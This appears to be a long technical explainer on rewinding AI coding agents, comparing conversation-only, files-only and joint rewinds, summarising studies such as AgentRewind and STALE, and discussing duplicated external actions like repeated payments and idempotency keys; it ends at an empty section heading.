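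Some tools check whether a file has changed since the agent last read it. Claude Code used to refuse any edit to a file that had changed. According to Anthropic, since version 2.1.208 its Edit tool goes ahead if the old text matches the current file exactly and only once, and if the program can read the file without asking the user for permission. The result includes a note about other changes to prompt the agent to reread the file before any edit that depends on the surrounding text. The looser rule avoids needless failures, but an agent editing a different line from the one that changed now gets a note instead of an error.

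Anthropic's Write tool, which replaces whole files, has weaker checks. Older models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, must have read an existing file in the current conversation before they overwrite it. Since version 2.1.228, newer models can usually overwrite a file they have never read. Requiring a prior read doesn't help after the rewind in the example, because the agent read the configuration file at prompt 2 and that read is still in the conversation. Anthropic's description of Write doesn't cover files that changed after the agent read them, so it is safest to assume that the overwrite goes through.

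Other tools are stricter. *agent-code-lib 0.9.5*, an open-source library for building agents, rejects an edit if the file's modification time differs from the time it recorded when the agent last read the file. The model then has to read the file again. This check should work well after a files-only rewind, since restoring a file normally changes its modification time.

A conversation-only rewind could defeat a check that a file hasn't changed since the agent last read it, because the library records readings in a program cache separate from the conversation. Suppose the agent read the configuration file again at prompt 4, after its own edit, and the cache recorded that reading. If the user then rewinds the conversation to before prompt 4 and the program doesn't reset the cache to match, the check finds the file unchanged since the last reading and allows an edit, even though that reading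 is no longer in the agent's context. A rewind function built on such a check needs to rewind the record of readings together with the conversation.

After a partial rewind, an edit tool that accepts inexact matches can hide the one signal that the agent's memory is out of date, which is a failed edit. *Source code for oats.tool.edit* documents a tool that tries an exact match first, then looks for the most similar block of text with more than 80 percent confidence, and as a last resort rebuilds the whole file with the change applied. Its documentation presents these steps as help for models that struggle to match text exactly. Suppose the user rewinds only the conversation and then asks the agent to double the timeout. The agent remembers 30, so it asks the tool to replace `timeout = 30` with `timeout = 60`, but the file already contains `timeout = 60`. An exact-match tool would fail, and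 the agent would read the file and learn the current value. By the similarity measure in Python's difflib module, which this tool imports, the two lines are 92 percent alike. The tool could therefore match the existing line, replace 60 with 60 and report that the edit worked.

Later steps can expose an error that an edit tool let through. If the user has installed a language plugin, Claude Code can report type errors after each edit. Those reports would catch a call to a function that a rewind had removed, but not a wrong number in a configuration file.

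### Whether models notice without a signal

An agent could avoid most of these problems by rereading files before relying on them. The evidence suggests that models often don't, at least when nothing prompts them to.

The closest test to a files-only rewind comes from Liu and colleagues. They took 40 questions that require facts from several documents, saved the documents as files, and changed one or more key sentences in each set to something plausible but false. The agent could search and read files but had no shell. As soon as it read an altered sentence, the test program restored the original, leaving the altered version in the agent's context and the original on disk. The researchers marked the agent's answer against the original.

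All three models answered all 40 questions correctly when the researchers altered nothing, but they did much worse when the files changed. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40. In the alert condition, the program added a line to the context naming the file that had changed. Concord is the researchers' own repair system.

| Model | No signal | Alert | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|
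| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 40 |

The number of correct answers with no signal probably overstates how often the models noticed, because an agent could also get the answer right if the altered sentence didn't matter much or if the agent happened to open the file again for another reason. In the GLM 5.2 runs, which the researchers examined in detail, an agent that failed had usually read the false sentence, formed an answer and later repeated it, often with the false name or number in it.

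An alert helped only when the agent acted on it. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases when it reread a file after the alert, and in 6 of the 22 when it didn't. Showing the agent exactly what had changed raised its score from 23 to 31 but used many more tokens, the units of text that models process.

Concord records which file each tool result came from and watches that file for changes, so the model doesn't have to notice them. If the change is small, Concord replaces the outdated text in the context with the current text. If the change is larger, it leaves the old result out of the next request and tells the agent to read the file again. With Concord, all three models answered every question correctly and used 46 percent fewer tokens than with the method that showed them the changes. The test was small and covered only files and one kind of change, and the researchers warn against treating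 40 out of 40 as a guarantee. Their prototype only detects changes made through one patch tool, so a rewind function that writes files another way would have to report its changes to Concord.

The test differs from a real files-only rewind because the agent did not know that anyone had edited the files. After a rewind, the agent's context contains its own edit, and the user's next message may hint that something has changed. A hint such as "let's try this another way" could lead the agent to check the files, or to undo the edit by hand, as in the Cursor request. The test also altered only sentences in files, so the agent could correct its mistake by rereading them. It did not include test results, plans or decisions.

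*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell that something they learned earlier in a conversation no longer holds. In each of its 400 scenarios, a user says something and later mentions a fact that makes it out of date, without pointing this out. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers embedded each pair of statements in up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation and asked the models three questions per scenario, 1,200 in all. One asked directly whether the old fact still held. Another was a request that took the old fact for granted, such as one for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third asked for something that depended on the new fact but mentioned neither fact, such as a commute plan for the week.

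Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score among the existing models, 55.2 percent, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 percent. When the old and new statements concerned the same fact, such as the city where the user lives, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the outdated fact 92 percent of the time if asked directly. But when a question took the old fact for granted, the model resisted it only 30 percent of the time. So a model may recognise a stale belief and still go along with a request that assumes it. Someone who resends an old prompt after a conversation-only rewind is making that kind of request.

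The models also did worse when one fact undermined another indirectly, as with the broken leg and the cycling. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 92 to 69 percent on the direct question and from 30 to 14 percent on the question with the outdated assumption. "The tests pass" goes out of date in the same indirect way, because the rewind changes the configuration file but not the test report.

STALE covers conversations about everyday life, and the researchers deliberately made the conflicts subtle. A coding agent that opens the configuration file will see a plain 60, which is much easier to interpret than a remark about a broken leg. But in STALE the newer fact was always somewhere in the conversation, whereas after a partial rewind it may be only on disk.

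Putting the newer fact in front of the model isn't always enough. Chao and colleagues tested LightMem, a system that stores facts from conversations and retrieves them when they seem relevant. Even when LightMem had retrieved the newer statement, it failed 99 percent of the questions that assumed the old one. The researchers then built a prototype, CUPMEM, that identifies which older facts a new statement invalidates and marks them as stale as soon as the statement arrives. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, this raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68 percent. CUPMEM had to infer which facts were stale, but a rewind function already has a record of the files it just restored.

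## Choosing whether to rewind the conversation, the files or both

Rewinding both the conversation and the files keeps them consistent but discards any useful work done since the checkpoint. Rewinding only one keeps some of that work but risks a mismatch, so the right choice depends on what each contains.

### Three questions to ask first

1. Are the files worth keeping? They are if someone has read the changes and the tests pass on the files as they are now.
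2. Is the conversation worth keeping? It is if it contains something the agent couldn't find out again. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) draws a useful line between facts an agent can look up with more tool calls and facts that depend on the history, such as a constraint that came to light during an earlier attempt. File listings and test logs are in the first group. The user's reason for wanting a long timeout is in the second, unless someone wrote it down in the project.
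3. Did anything escape the checkpoint? Shell commands and messages to other people are the usual cases.

The first two answers determine which half to rewind.

| | Conversation worth keeping | Conversation not worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| **Files worth keeping** | Carry on, or summarise if the context is long | Rewind the conversation only |
| **Files not worth keeping** | Rewind the files only | Rewind both |

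Rewinding only the conversation makes sense when the agent has written good code after a long detour. Suppose the agent tries two retry libraries, gives up on both and then writes twenty lines of its own that pass the tests. Its context still contains two half-finished designs. The user can rewind the conversation to before the detour, keep the files, and replace the old prompt, this time telling the agent that retries now work and which file to read.

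Rewinding only the files makes sense when a useful discussion ended in a bad edit. For example, a user may have spent half an hour explaining which customers need a long timeout, only for the agent to change the timeout for everyone. The explanation exists only in the conversation, so the user keeps the conversation, restores the files, and tells the agent that its edit is gone and that any test results from after the edit no longer apply.

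Rewinding both the conversation and the files makes sense when the agent has gone in the wrong direction. If it misread the request at prompt 3 and spent five prompts building the wrong feature, neither the code nor the discussion of it is worth much. The next prompt should still explain the misreading, or the agent may repeat it.

The third question affects what to do before rewinding. In the running example, restoring both the conversation and the files would leave the script with its new name. The user can avoid this by asking the agent to rename it back first, while the conversation still records the change, and then rewinding both. Only the email would then be out of step with the conversation. If shell commands made most of the changes, a file rewind restores very little and Git is the better tool.

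### How far back to go

The newest checkpoint isn't always a good place to resume. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent editing a document whose approved version is saved as checkpoint A. The agent saves an experimental edit as checkpoint B, the edit fails a required check, and a later tool call breaks. Restoring B, the latest checkpoint, would bring back the rejected edit, so the agent should resume from A, provided that A's approval still applies.

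Zhang and Liu note that this mistake can go unnoticed when the final result is good, because the agent might restore B exactly and repair the document afterwards. They also allow for cases where no checkpoint is safe to continue from. If it is unclear whether a tool call changed something outside the session, the agent should stop, because a retry could make the change twice.

A problem may also begin well before its first symptom. *HerAgent* (2026) studied agents that set up software projects in blocks of commands. One project failed in block 5 because of a faulty build in block 3. Versions of the agent that repaired single commands kept working on the symptom, and a version that could only regenerate the whole script risked losing good work. Across the study's projects, repairing the current block was enough for common faults, but going back mattered in the rarer cases where an earlier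 block had caused the failure.

### AgentRewind and MettleBench

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, compared rewinding both halves with rewinding either one. Their program, also called AgentRewind, runs between the agent and its tools. At each call to the language model it records the context $c_t$, and it commits the workspace $s_t$ to a hidden Git repository. A checkpoint is the pair

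$$d_t = (c_t,\ s_t)$$

so the two halves always come from the same moment.

In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to rewind. One tool lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each, and another returns to the checkpoint the agent chooses. The second tool requires a note about the failed attempt. AgentRewind then restarts the agent's process, restores the files, and loads the earlier messages and tool results from its log without rerunning anything. It adds the new note to the restored context, along with the notes from any previous rewinds. Recovery does not cover network requests, outside services or running processes.

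The researchers tested this on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has a hidden, ordered checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program returns feedback on the first requirement the work fails, and the agent can try again. The run ends when the agent meets every requirement or fails the same one in five consecutive submissions. There is no limit on steps or time.

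The requirements of a task all depend on the same files, so work on one can prevent the agent from meeting another. In one task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a Git repository's history and recover colleagues' lost commits, which no branch points to any more. If the agent cleans the history first, it permanently destroys those commits.

Zhuang and colleagues ran four strategies three times each with GPT-5.4. An agent that carried on after each rejection completed 62.2 percent of the tasks. One that started again from the original files, with a record of its earlier failures, completed 78.0 percent, and one with AgentRewind completed 87.8 percent. When a second model reviewed every action for safety, the agent completed 34.1 percent. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the figures for carrying on, starting again and AgentRewind were 33.7, 43.1 and 51.2 percent. The gap between the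 last two was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.10). AgentRewind's advantage was modest on the tasks that took the fewest steps and much larger on the longer tasks.

AgentRewind also raised the success rate of two other agent programs running GPT-5.4, from 58.5 to 81.7 percent in one and from 67.1 to 82.9 percent in the other.

One task shows how the strategies differ. An agent running on GPT-5.4 mini had to repair the FITS code in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and build a catalogue of image files. FITS is a file format for astronomical images. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, and the agent had to leave them unchanged.

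- The agent that carried on repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. It later made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and it finished with 9 of 10 requirements met.
- The agent that started again got the original files back on every one of its 26 restarts, but lost its library repairs each time. Its last attempt met 8 requirements.
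- The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake with the setting. It then went back to just before it had run the catalogue program, which restored the six files and kept the repairs. Its note recorded what the wrong setting had done, and it went on to meet all 10 requirements.

### Rewinding one half at a time

To find out which parts of AgentRewind mattered, Zhuang and colleagues ran versions with one part switched off. The table also includes the agent that carried on without rewinding. The numbers of tasks are calculated from the percentages. Checklist progress is the average share of the checklist that the agent completed before its first unmet requirement.

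| What the rewind restores | Note from the failed attempt | Tasks completed | Number out of 82 | Checklist progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and files | Yes | 87.8% | 72 | 94.3% |
| Files only | Yes | 65.9% | 54 | 77.9% |
| Nothing (no rewind) | No | 62.2% | 51 | 81.4% |
| Conversation and files | No | 51.2% | 42 | 69.4% |
| Conversation only | Yes | 43.9% | 36 | 63.5% |

Rewinding only the conversation did worse than not rewinding at all, by 15 tasks. In both cases the agent faced the same damaged files, but after the rewind its context no longer contained the steps that had damaged them. On these tasks, a tidier context and a note didn't make up for losing that record.

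Rewinding only the files came out about level with not rewinding. It completed three more tasks, but its checklist progress was 3.5 points lower.

Restoring only the files let the agent complete 3 more tasks, while restoring only the conversation led it to complete 15 fewer. If these effects simply added up, the agent would have completed 39 tasks with both restored, but it completed 72.

Rewinding both the conversation and the files without a note also did worse than carrying on, probably because the researchers set the model to choose its most likely output at each step. With the same context and files, it would tend to make the same decision again. A person who rewinds both and then types a different prompt avoids this, because the new prompt partly serves the same purpose as the note. Resending the old prompt comes close to repeating the condition that did worse.

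### How far these results apply to a person's rewind

The size of the gaps is uncertain. The full version and the agent that carried on each had three runs, but Zhuang and colleagues don't state how many runs the three reduced versions had or report any spread. In the main comparison, about a quarter of the combinations of task, strategy and model didn't end the same way in all three runs. A gap of three tasks could therefore easily be chance, but a gap of 15 is much less likely to be.

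The researchers also don't say whether they told the agent in the conversation-only version that its workspace had stayed as it was before the rewind. According to the appendix, each reduced version changed exactly one setting of the rewind module. If the agent wasn't told, it probably expected its old files back, and the 43.9 percent was measured under a mismatch it didn't know about. Someone who picks "Restore conversation" from a menu knows that the files will stay and can tell the agent. The same doubt applies to the files-only version, where the agent kept a full record of edits that had disappeared from disk.

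The agent also chose every rewind, usually after a program had rejected its work. It therefore tended to go back when something was wrong with the files, and the procedure above never recommends rewinding only the conversation in that situation. People rewind only the conversation when the code is good but the discussion is a mess, and the experiment has little bearing on that case.

Finally, MettleBench contains many mistakes that are hard to repair. Zhuang and colleagues deliberately used operations with no built-in undo, such as deleting a database column, though they write that they added no artificial traps and supplied, for every task, a solution that never goes back. They also mention that 76 of the 82 tasks contain no Git repository. In the Astropy case, a developer who had committed the six files could have restored them with one command, and carrying on would probably have worked.

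The difference was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks that the researchers used unchanged. AgentRewind completed 83.1 percent, the agent that carried on 78.7 percent, and the agent that started again 70.8 percent. AgentRewind's lead over the agent that carried on is about four tasks, and the researchers again reported no spread. MettleBench draws some of its tasks from the same source, so the two results aren't fully independent.

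Other work gives reason to doubt that agents generally know when to rewind. In *Travel Back To Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave a rewind tool to Qwen3-4B, a small model, and tested it with four prompting methods in two puzzle games and two simulated environments. Without extra training, the tool slightly lowered the success rate in ten of the sixteen combinations, and the largest gain was 4.1 points. After the researchers trained the model to rewind and write notes, rewinding helped in all four environments, by 1.3 to 10.9 points. GPT-5.4 benefited from rewinding on MettleBench without such training, which may reflect the larger model, the tasks or the automatic feedback.

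### Correcting, summarising or starting again

There are three simpler alternatives to rewinding. The easiest is to leave everything in place and ask the agent to correct its mistake. This works well when the agent can see the mistake and reverse it, and it avoids mismatches between the conversation and the files because neither is rewound. The MettleBench agent completed 51 tasks this way.

A test by Zhuang and colleagues suggests that after several failed corrections, asking for another is unlikely to help. They took 50 runs in which the agent had got stuck, copied the context and files of each, and restarted from there with and without the rewind tool. Both agents received a record of the failure and a request to work out what had gone wrong. The agent that could only go forward completed 4 of the 50 tasks (8 percent), while the one that could rewind completed 15 (30 percent). An agent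 that carried on had already failed in every one of these runs, so the 8 percent doesn't apply to ordinary mistakes.

Summarising is the main alternative to rewinding only the conversation. In Claude Code, "Summarize from here" replaces everything after a chosen prompt with a summary, and the user can add instructions about what to keep. Anthropic suggests it for a long debugging session whose original instructions still matter. After the detour through two retry libraries, a summary could record that the agent wrote its own code, which file contains it, and why the libraries didn't work. After a conversation-only rewind, the user would have to type in all three facts. Summarising seems the safer way to keep good code while clearing out a messy discussion, though neither study above compared it with rewinding only the conversation. A summary can preserve a wrong idea, so a full rewind is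 better when the discussion misled the agent.

Starting again removes all errors from the context and the files, but it also discards all correct work, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the agent has already done. Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, measured this for a different problem, a tool call that fails temporarily. They interrupted 30 simulated tasks late in the run, using Qwen3 30B, and compared four ways to recover. Rollback here means returning both the conversation and the tools' data to the start of the interrupted turn. The last column shows the total energy of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of correct runs.

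| Recovery | Correct runs out of 30 | Energy per run (joules) | Energy per correct run (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start again | 28 | 1,711 | 1,833 |
| Continue with an error notice | 24 | 1,208 | 1,510 |
| Continue, with the tools' actual state in the notice | 26 | 1,337 | 1,543 |
| Rollback | 27 | 1,295 | 1,439 |

Starting again was the most reliable and the most expensive. After early failures the order changed, and starting again used 22 percent less energy per correct run than continuing. The researchers derive a condition for when this happens. Let $S$ be the energy spent before the failure, $E$ the energy of a complete new attempt, and $p_R$ and $p_K$ the chances of success after restarting and after continuing. Let $\Delta$ be any extra energy that continuing uses beyond the estimated cost of the unfinished work. Starting again then costs $S + E$ in all, while continuing costs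 about $E + \Delta$, since the energy already spent counts towards the task. Dividing each total by its chance of success gives the energy per correct run, so starting again is cheaper when

$$\frac{S + E}{p_R} < \frac{E + \Delta}{p_K}$$

With the success counts in the table, $p_R/p_K$ is 28/24, or about 1.17. If $\Delta$ is zero, $S + E$ must be below about $1.17E$, so starting again is worth it only while the agent has used less than about a sixth of the energy of a full attempt. The fraction will differ for other models and tasks, but the same reasoning applies to a user's time or token bill. A new session repeats very little work if the agent goes wrong at the second prompt, but if it goes wrong at the thirtieth, a rewind that keeps the first 29 is usually better.

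### Joint or separate rewinds

Someone building a rewind function has to decide whether to let users restore the conversation and the files separately. AgentRewind's results favour a single operation that restores both and adds a note. Fewer things can go wrong with it, and users don't need to understand stale beliefs to use it safely.

Ye and colleagues trained an agent that normally rewound both the environment and the conversation, keeping a short note from the abandoned attempt. They also tested it on two games with the full text of that attempt instead of the note, which resembles rewinding only the files. Its success rate over up to three attempts fell from 95.3 to 69.7 percent in MineSweeper and from 93.7 to 87.2 percent in Sokoban. The model was small and may handle long histories badly, but the comparison suggests that a good note can help an agent more than the full conversation.

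*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite choice. The system restores files, running processes and some remote databases, but deliberately leaves the conversation as it is. The researchers argue that discarding the history would lose evidence of what had failed, and that leaving the context alone avoids interfering with the agent program's own summaries and memory. They accept that an unexplained history can mislead the agent, so after a rewind the system adds a description of the restored state and of what happened in earlier attempts from that point.

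An agent with Planarian scored 15 times as high as one without it in a version of Mario, and 1.4 times as high in two other games. But Guo and colleagues didn't test a version that also rewound the conversation, so we can't tell from these scores which design is better. If the agent gets a clear account of what changed, a files-only rewind may do much better than it did on MettleBench. There is little evidence on any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any rollback mechanism.

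The best argument for separate rewinds is that the user often has information the program lacks. A program can detect which files changed since a checkpoint, but not whether the user likes the new code or whether a discussion contains a decision nobody wrote down. If a tool always restored both, the user couldn't discard the code and keep the discussion, or the reverse. On the current evidence, restoring both with a note makes sense as the default, and as the only option when an agent rewinds itself without having checked its files. People should still be able to rewind only one, provided the program tells the agent which one was not rewound.

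If a tool can only rewind the conversation and files together, a user can still keep good code in a project that uses Git. They commit the files, rewind, and run `git restore .` to bring back the committed versions. This works as long as the rewind doesn't change the project's Git history. The next prompt needs to tell the agent that the files are ahead of the conversation.

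## Rewinding after the agent has acted on outside systems

Even a rewind that restores both the conversation and the files leaves an email the agent sent in the recipient's inbox. Restoring a checkpoint overwrites data only on machines that the agent program controls. A payment is recorded at a bank, and a pushed commit is on a Git server and the computers of everyone who has since downloaded it. The agent program has no older copy of these records to restore, and it usually has no permission to overwrite them. *LogAct* (2026), a proposal for running agents from a shared log, also concludes that checkpointing the outside environment is probably not feasible for agents in general, and that their actions can be arbitrary code with no undo.

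An outside action can also leave the user's own machine in a confusing state. Suppose the agent in the running example had committed the new timeout at prompt 4 and pushed it. Restoring the project's files puts the timeout back to 30, but the commit with 60 remains in the project's Git history and on the server. Git now lists the restored file as an uncommitted change from 60 to 30. The next time the agent commits the whole folder, it will include that change, probably under a message about something else.

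### The output commit problem

Distributed systems, in which several computers work together by sending messages, have the same difficulty, which researchers call the output commit problem. It arises when a program that can roll back sends output to something that can't, such as a printer or a bank. If the program then returns to a point before it sent the output, its state no longer accounts for what has happened outside. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the problem to agents and cites Strom and Yemini (1985) and a survey by Elnozahy and colleagues (2002) as the earlier work.

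The standard remedy is to delay each output until the program has saved enough to recover its state at the moment of sending. After a crash, the program restarts from its checkpoint, replays the logged inputs and reaches the same state. At worst it sends the same message again, and the receiver can recognise and discard the copy.

This works only if the rerun produces the same message. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) describes such recovery as reconstructing a fixed computation, but an agent's work is not fixed. Zheng and colleagues point out that rounding differences in graphics chips can make a language model produce different text from the same context, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness.

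The remedy also assumes that the program goes back only because of a failure, and no further than necessary. But a user who rewinds chooses the checkpoint, and may choose one from before an email sent an hour ago. The program can't prevent this by changing when it sends messages, unless it holds each one until the user gives up the option of rewinding past it.

### Repeated actions and services that have moved on

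A restored agent may repeat an action that is no longer in its context, as with the second email to the colleague. In Zheng and colleagues' example, an agent transfers $500 to Bob, a later step fails, and the program returns to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent sends the money again, and the bank now has two transfers that look legitimate.

Wu and colleagues found the same fault in an invoice workflow built with LangGraph, which saves a checkpoint only after a node finishes. The workflow made the payment and fetched the receipt in one node. If the receipt didn't arrive, the latest checkpoint still listed the payment as approved and pending, so the agent paid again under the same approval.

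Repeating an action may also leave behind something that nobody manages. In another example from Wu and colleagues, an agent requests a new cloud credential, planning to record its identifier and then revoke the old one. The service creates the credential, but the agent fails before recording the identifier. After the restore, the agent requests another credential and manages that one. The first new credential stays active, with no record of it on the agent's side. They call this an orphaned effect.

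The restored agent can also make a mistake on an action it is taking for the first time, because the service is no longer in the state that the context describes. Wu and colleagues built a mailbox service that applies each command to whichever mailbox is selected. An agent prepares a forwarding rule for a test mailbox, and later selects the real mailbox to check a setting. If the user rewinds only the conversation to the point where the agent was about to create the rule, the context refers to the test mailbox, but the service still has the real one selected. The agent creates the rule in the real mailbox, and the service starts forwarding real mail. The same can happen with a cloud account or database connection that the agent switched after the checkpoint.

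Rewinding can also restore a single-use approval that the agent has already used, with no record that it was used. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated approval service. The service accepted a used approval in both trials when it checked only that the approval was genuine, but rejected used approvals when it kept a list of them.

Exact names prevent some of these errors. Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 expressions in their benchmark runs that tied the saved state to outside circumstances, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. A plan to "forward mail from the current mailbox" changes meaning when a different mailbox is selected. Including the mailbox's address in the call prevents this. If the service doesn't let the call name the mailbox, the agent should select it again immediately before acting.

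### Idempotency keys after a rewind

The usual protection against repeated actions is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The server stores the label with the result. If another request arrives with the same label, the server returns the stored result instead of acting again.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that ordinary retries cause exactly one effect if the service carries out at most one request per key and the sender repeats the request under the same key until it gets an answer. This holds even if the original request was delayed rather than lost.

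Li then tested how agents use keys in practice. The agents worked in six simulated services, including billing, email and deployment, while the test program introduced faults such as timeouts. When every service accepted keys, the agents attached them in 98 percent of episodes, and the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 percent. In the cases where a request was slow to take effect and the agent sent it again, the outcome depended on the key:

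| Key on the repeated request | Cases | Share that caused a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as on the original | 432 | 0% |
| The original had no key | 56 | 68% |
| The agent made up a new key | 2 | 100% |

These agents could reuse a key because their first attempt was still in the context. A rewind removes that attempt from the context, so an agent that writes the request again will usually write a new key too.

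Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code with Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, against a simulated bank that recognises repeated transfers by a random reference number. The agent generated the reference itself, and the checkpoint came just before the transfer. The bank carried out the transfer twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 trials without one.

Ten trials with one model and a simulated bank can't show how often this happens in real use. But the cause applies to any model, because no model can reproduce a random value that is missing from its context. A more capable agent might check recent transfers before sending another. In Li's tests, the six strongest models usually checked before resending, and they duplicated only 0.5 percent of the writes whose confirmation had gone missing. But those agents had reason to check because they knew they had sent something,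 which a rewound agent doesn't know.

Checking can also come too early. Suppose an agent sends a request at time $t_0$, the service may take up to $\Delta$ to carry it out, and the service's list of past actions is out of date by up to $\lambda$. An empty list then proves nothing until

$$t_0 + \Delta + \lambda$$

Few services publish a value for $\Delta$. When a request had timed out but was still in progress, the six strongest models in Li's tests caused a duplicate in 56 percent of episodes. Waiting a minute or more before resending didn't help, because the agents mostly counted from the error message, and all 123 that did so caused a duplicate. Rewinding straight after a timeout makes this worse, because it removes $t_0$ from the context.

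Agent frameworks offer little protection against repeated or leftover effects. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 frameworks and found at least 45 reports of such effects, with reports for every framework. None of the frameworks ensured that a tool call took effect exactly once. CrewAI users reported that emails were sent again. Google warns users of its Agent Development Kit that a rewind can't undo external effects. Many of the reports don't involve rewinding. The one for Claude Code, for example, is about tools that ran twice after the user approved them. The survey is therefore good evidence that frameworks leave developers to prevent these effects, but weaker evidence that rewinds often cause them.

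### Recording an action before or after doing it

An agent program can keep its own record of outside actions, but it has to write each entry either before or after the action. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. In every run, they caused a failure between the action and the record, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. They counted the recovery as failed if the agent repeated an action that had already taken effect or skipped one that had never happened.

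Recording an action after taking it failed in 90 of the 96 workflows, and recording it beforehand failed in 93. If the program records a payment after making it, a crash between the two steps leaves no record, so the agent pays again. If the program records the payment first, a crash between the steps leaves a record of a payment that wasn't made, and the agent never makes it. Because the researchers placed every fault between the two steps, the figures don't measure how often a real session would fail there, but they do show that changing the order doesn't solve the problem.

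A rewind makes the gap much wider than a crash does. Let $t_a$ be the time at which an action takes effect and $t_w$ the slightly later time at which the program records it. A crash at time $f$ loses track of the action only if

$$t_a < f < t_w$$

which may be a fraction of a second. A rewind to a checkpoint at time $c$ loses track of every action with $t_a > c$, if the record is among the things the rewind restores. The record therefore has to be outside the recovery boundary. A log file in the project folder isn't, if the tool restores the whole folder as Cline does, and neither is a log on the disk of an E2B machine.

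The program writes two entries for each action, recording the attempt beforehand and the result afterward. If an attempt has no recorded result, its outcome is unknown. In the design described in *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026), the program doesn't repeat such an attempt by default. It waits for a human operator, who either enters the result or declares the attempt abandoned so that the program can run it again. If $k$ calls were in progress when the program crashed and the operator abandons them all, at most $k$ effects can happen twice.

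In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested a program that combines these two entries with keys and a check of the outside service after a crash. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it used a simulated service on a single machine. In 200 trials in which the program crashed and the action came up again, the full program caused no repeated effects, while each of three simpler programs caused 117.

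Xu then removed parts of the full program to see what each contributed. Without the log and the steps that depend on it, the keys still prevented duplicates, but in all 170 trials in one group, the service contained an effect that the program had no finished record of. With the log but no check of the service, there were again no duplicates, but all 100 actions that had taken effect just before a crash stayed unresolved because the program never checked whether they had happened.

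The protection slowed the program to about a seventh of the speed of the simplest version. But the trials used no live model, and a model's reply usually takes much longer than writing a log entry, so a working agent would probably slow down far less. A stricter limitation is that the full program marks an action as finished only after saving evidence of it. When Xu made those saves fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

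The results don't carry over directly to rewinds, because Xu recorded the models' requests in advance and replayed them word for word. In the test, the program computed the key from an identifier for the action, $a$, and a fingerprint of the request's content, $p$:

$$k = H(a,\ H(p))$$

Here $H$ turns any text into a short code, and different texts give different codes. After a rewind, the model may reword the note on a payment. That changes $p$ and therefore $k$, so the service would treat the second payment as new even though the program had kept the same $a$.

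*Nexus* (2026) shows why checking the finished work won't reveal such duplicates. Its experiment stopped an agent right after an outside service had saved the third of six stages, then let the agent recover under four settings. All 24 runs produced the correct final output, but the service had recorded 174 effects, when 24 runs of six stages needed only 144.

### Holding actions back until the work is settled

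An agent program can avoid some of these problems by delaying some actions. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built Atomix, which groups an agent's actions into transactions, sets of actions that should all take effect or not at all. In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them later, but holds the email until the whole transaction is complete. Meanwhile, the agent receives a message that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

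The researchers tested this with a real email and webhook endpoint in 500 trials. In each trial, a workflow prepared a message that should never be sent because a tool failed or timed out, a reading was out of date, a check rejected the work, or the agent had dropped the plan that the message was part of.

| Method | Unwanted messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Reverse the effects afterwards | 400 |
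| Return to a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix, with the message wrongly labelled | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Two older methods also sent no unwanted messages, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Every method delivered all 500 messages that should have gone out. The checkpoint method did badly because it retried calls that had already sent their message. In a separate test on customer-service tasks with many failed calls, the checkpoint method finished 16 of 30 tasks cleanly and Atomix finished 17. Atomix's advantage was therefore mainly in actions that can't be undone.

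*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design. It puts file changes in a temporary copy and holds outgoing actions in an outbox until the program has checked the whole task. If the check fails, Cordon discards both. In one test, it stopped all 45 risky workflows before anything went out, whereas adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14. Those workflows broke security policies, for example by putting a secret from a log file into a chat message, so this test didn't measure rewinding. The most relevant evidence is a smaller test in which all 15 checks of the resumed session passed after five scripted rollbacks.

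Holding actions back helps a person who rewinds only if the program hasn't yet released them. If it releases them at the end of each turn, the email in the running example is sent before the user decides to go back, so the program would have to hold it until the user accepts the change to the timeout. This is reasonable for a notice to a colleague but impossible when the agent needs an action's result to continue, such as the address of a server it has just created. Even within one transaction, Atomix sends irreversible actions one after another, so a failure after the first leaves the transaction partly done. The prototype also runs as a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that it prevents all duplicates after a crash.

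### A procedure for outside actions

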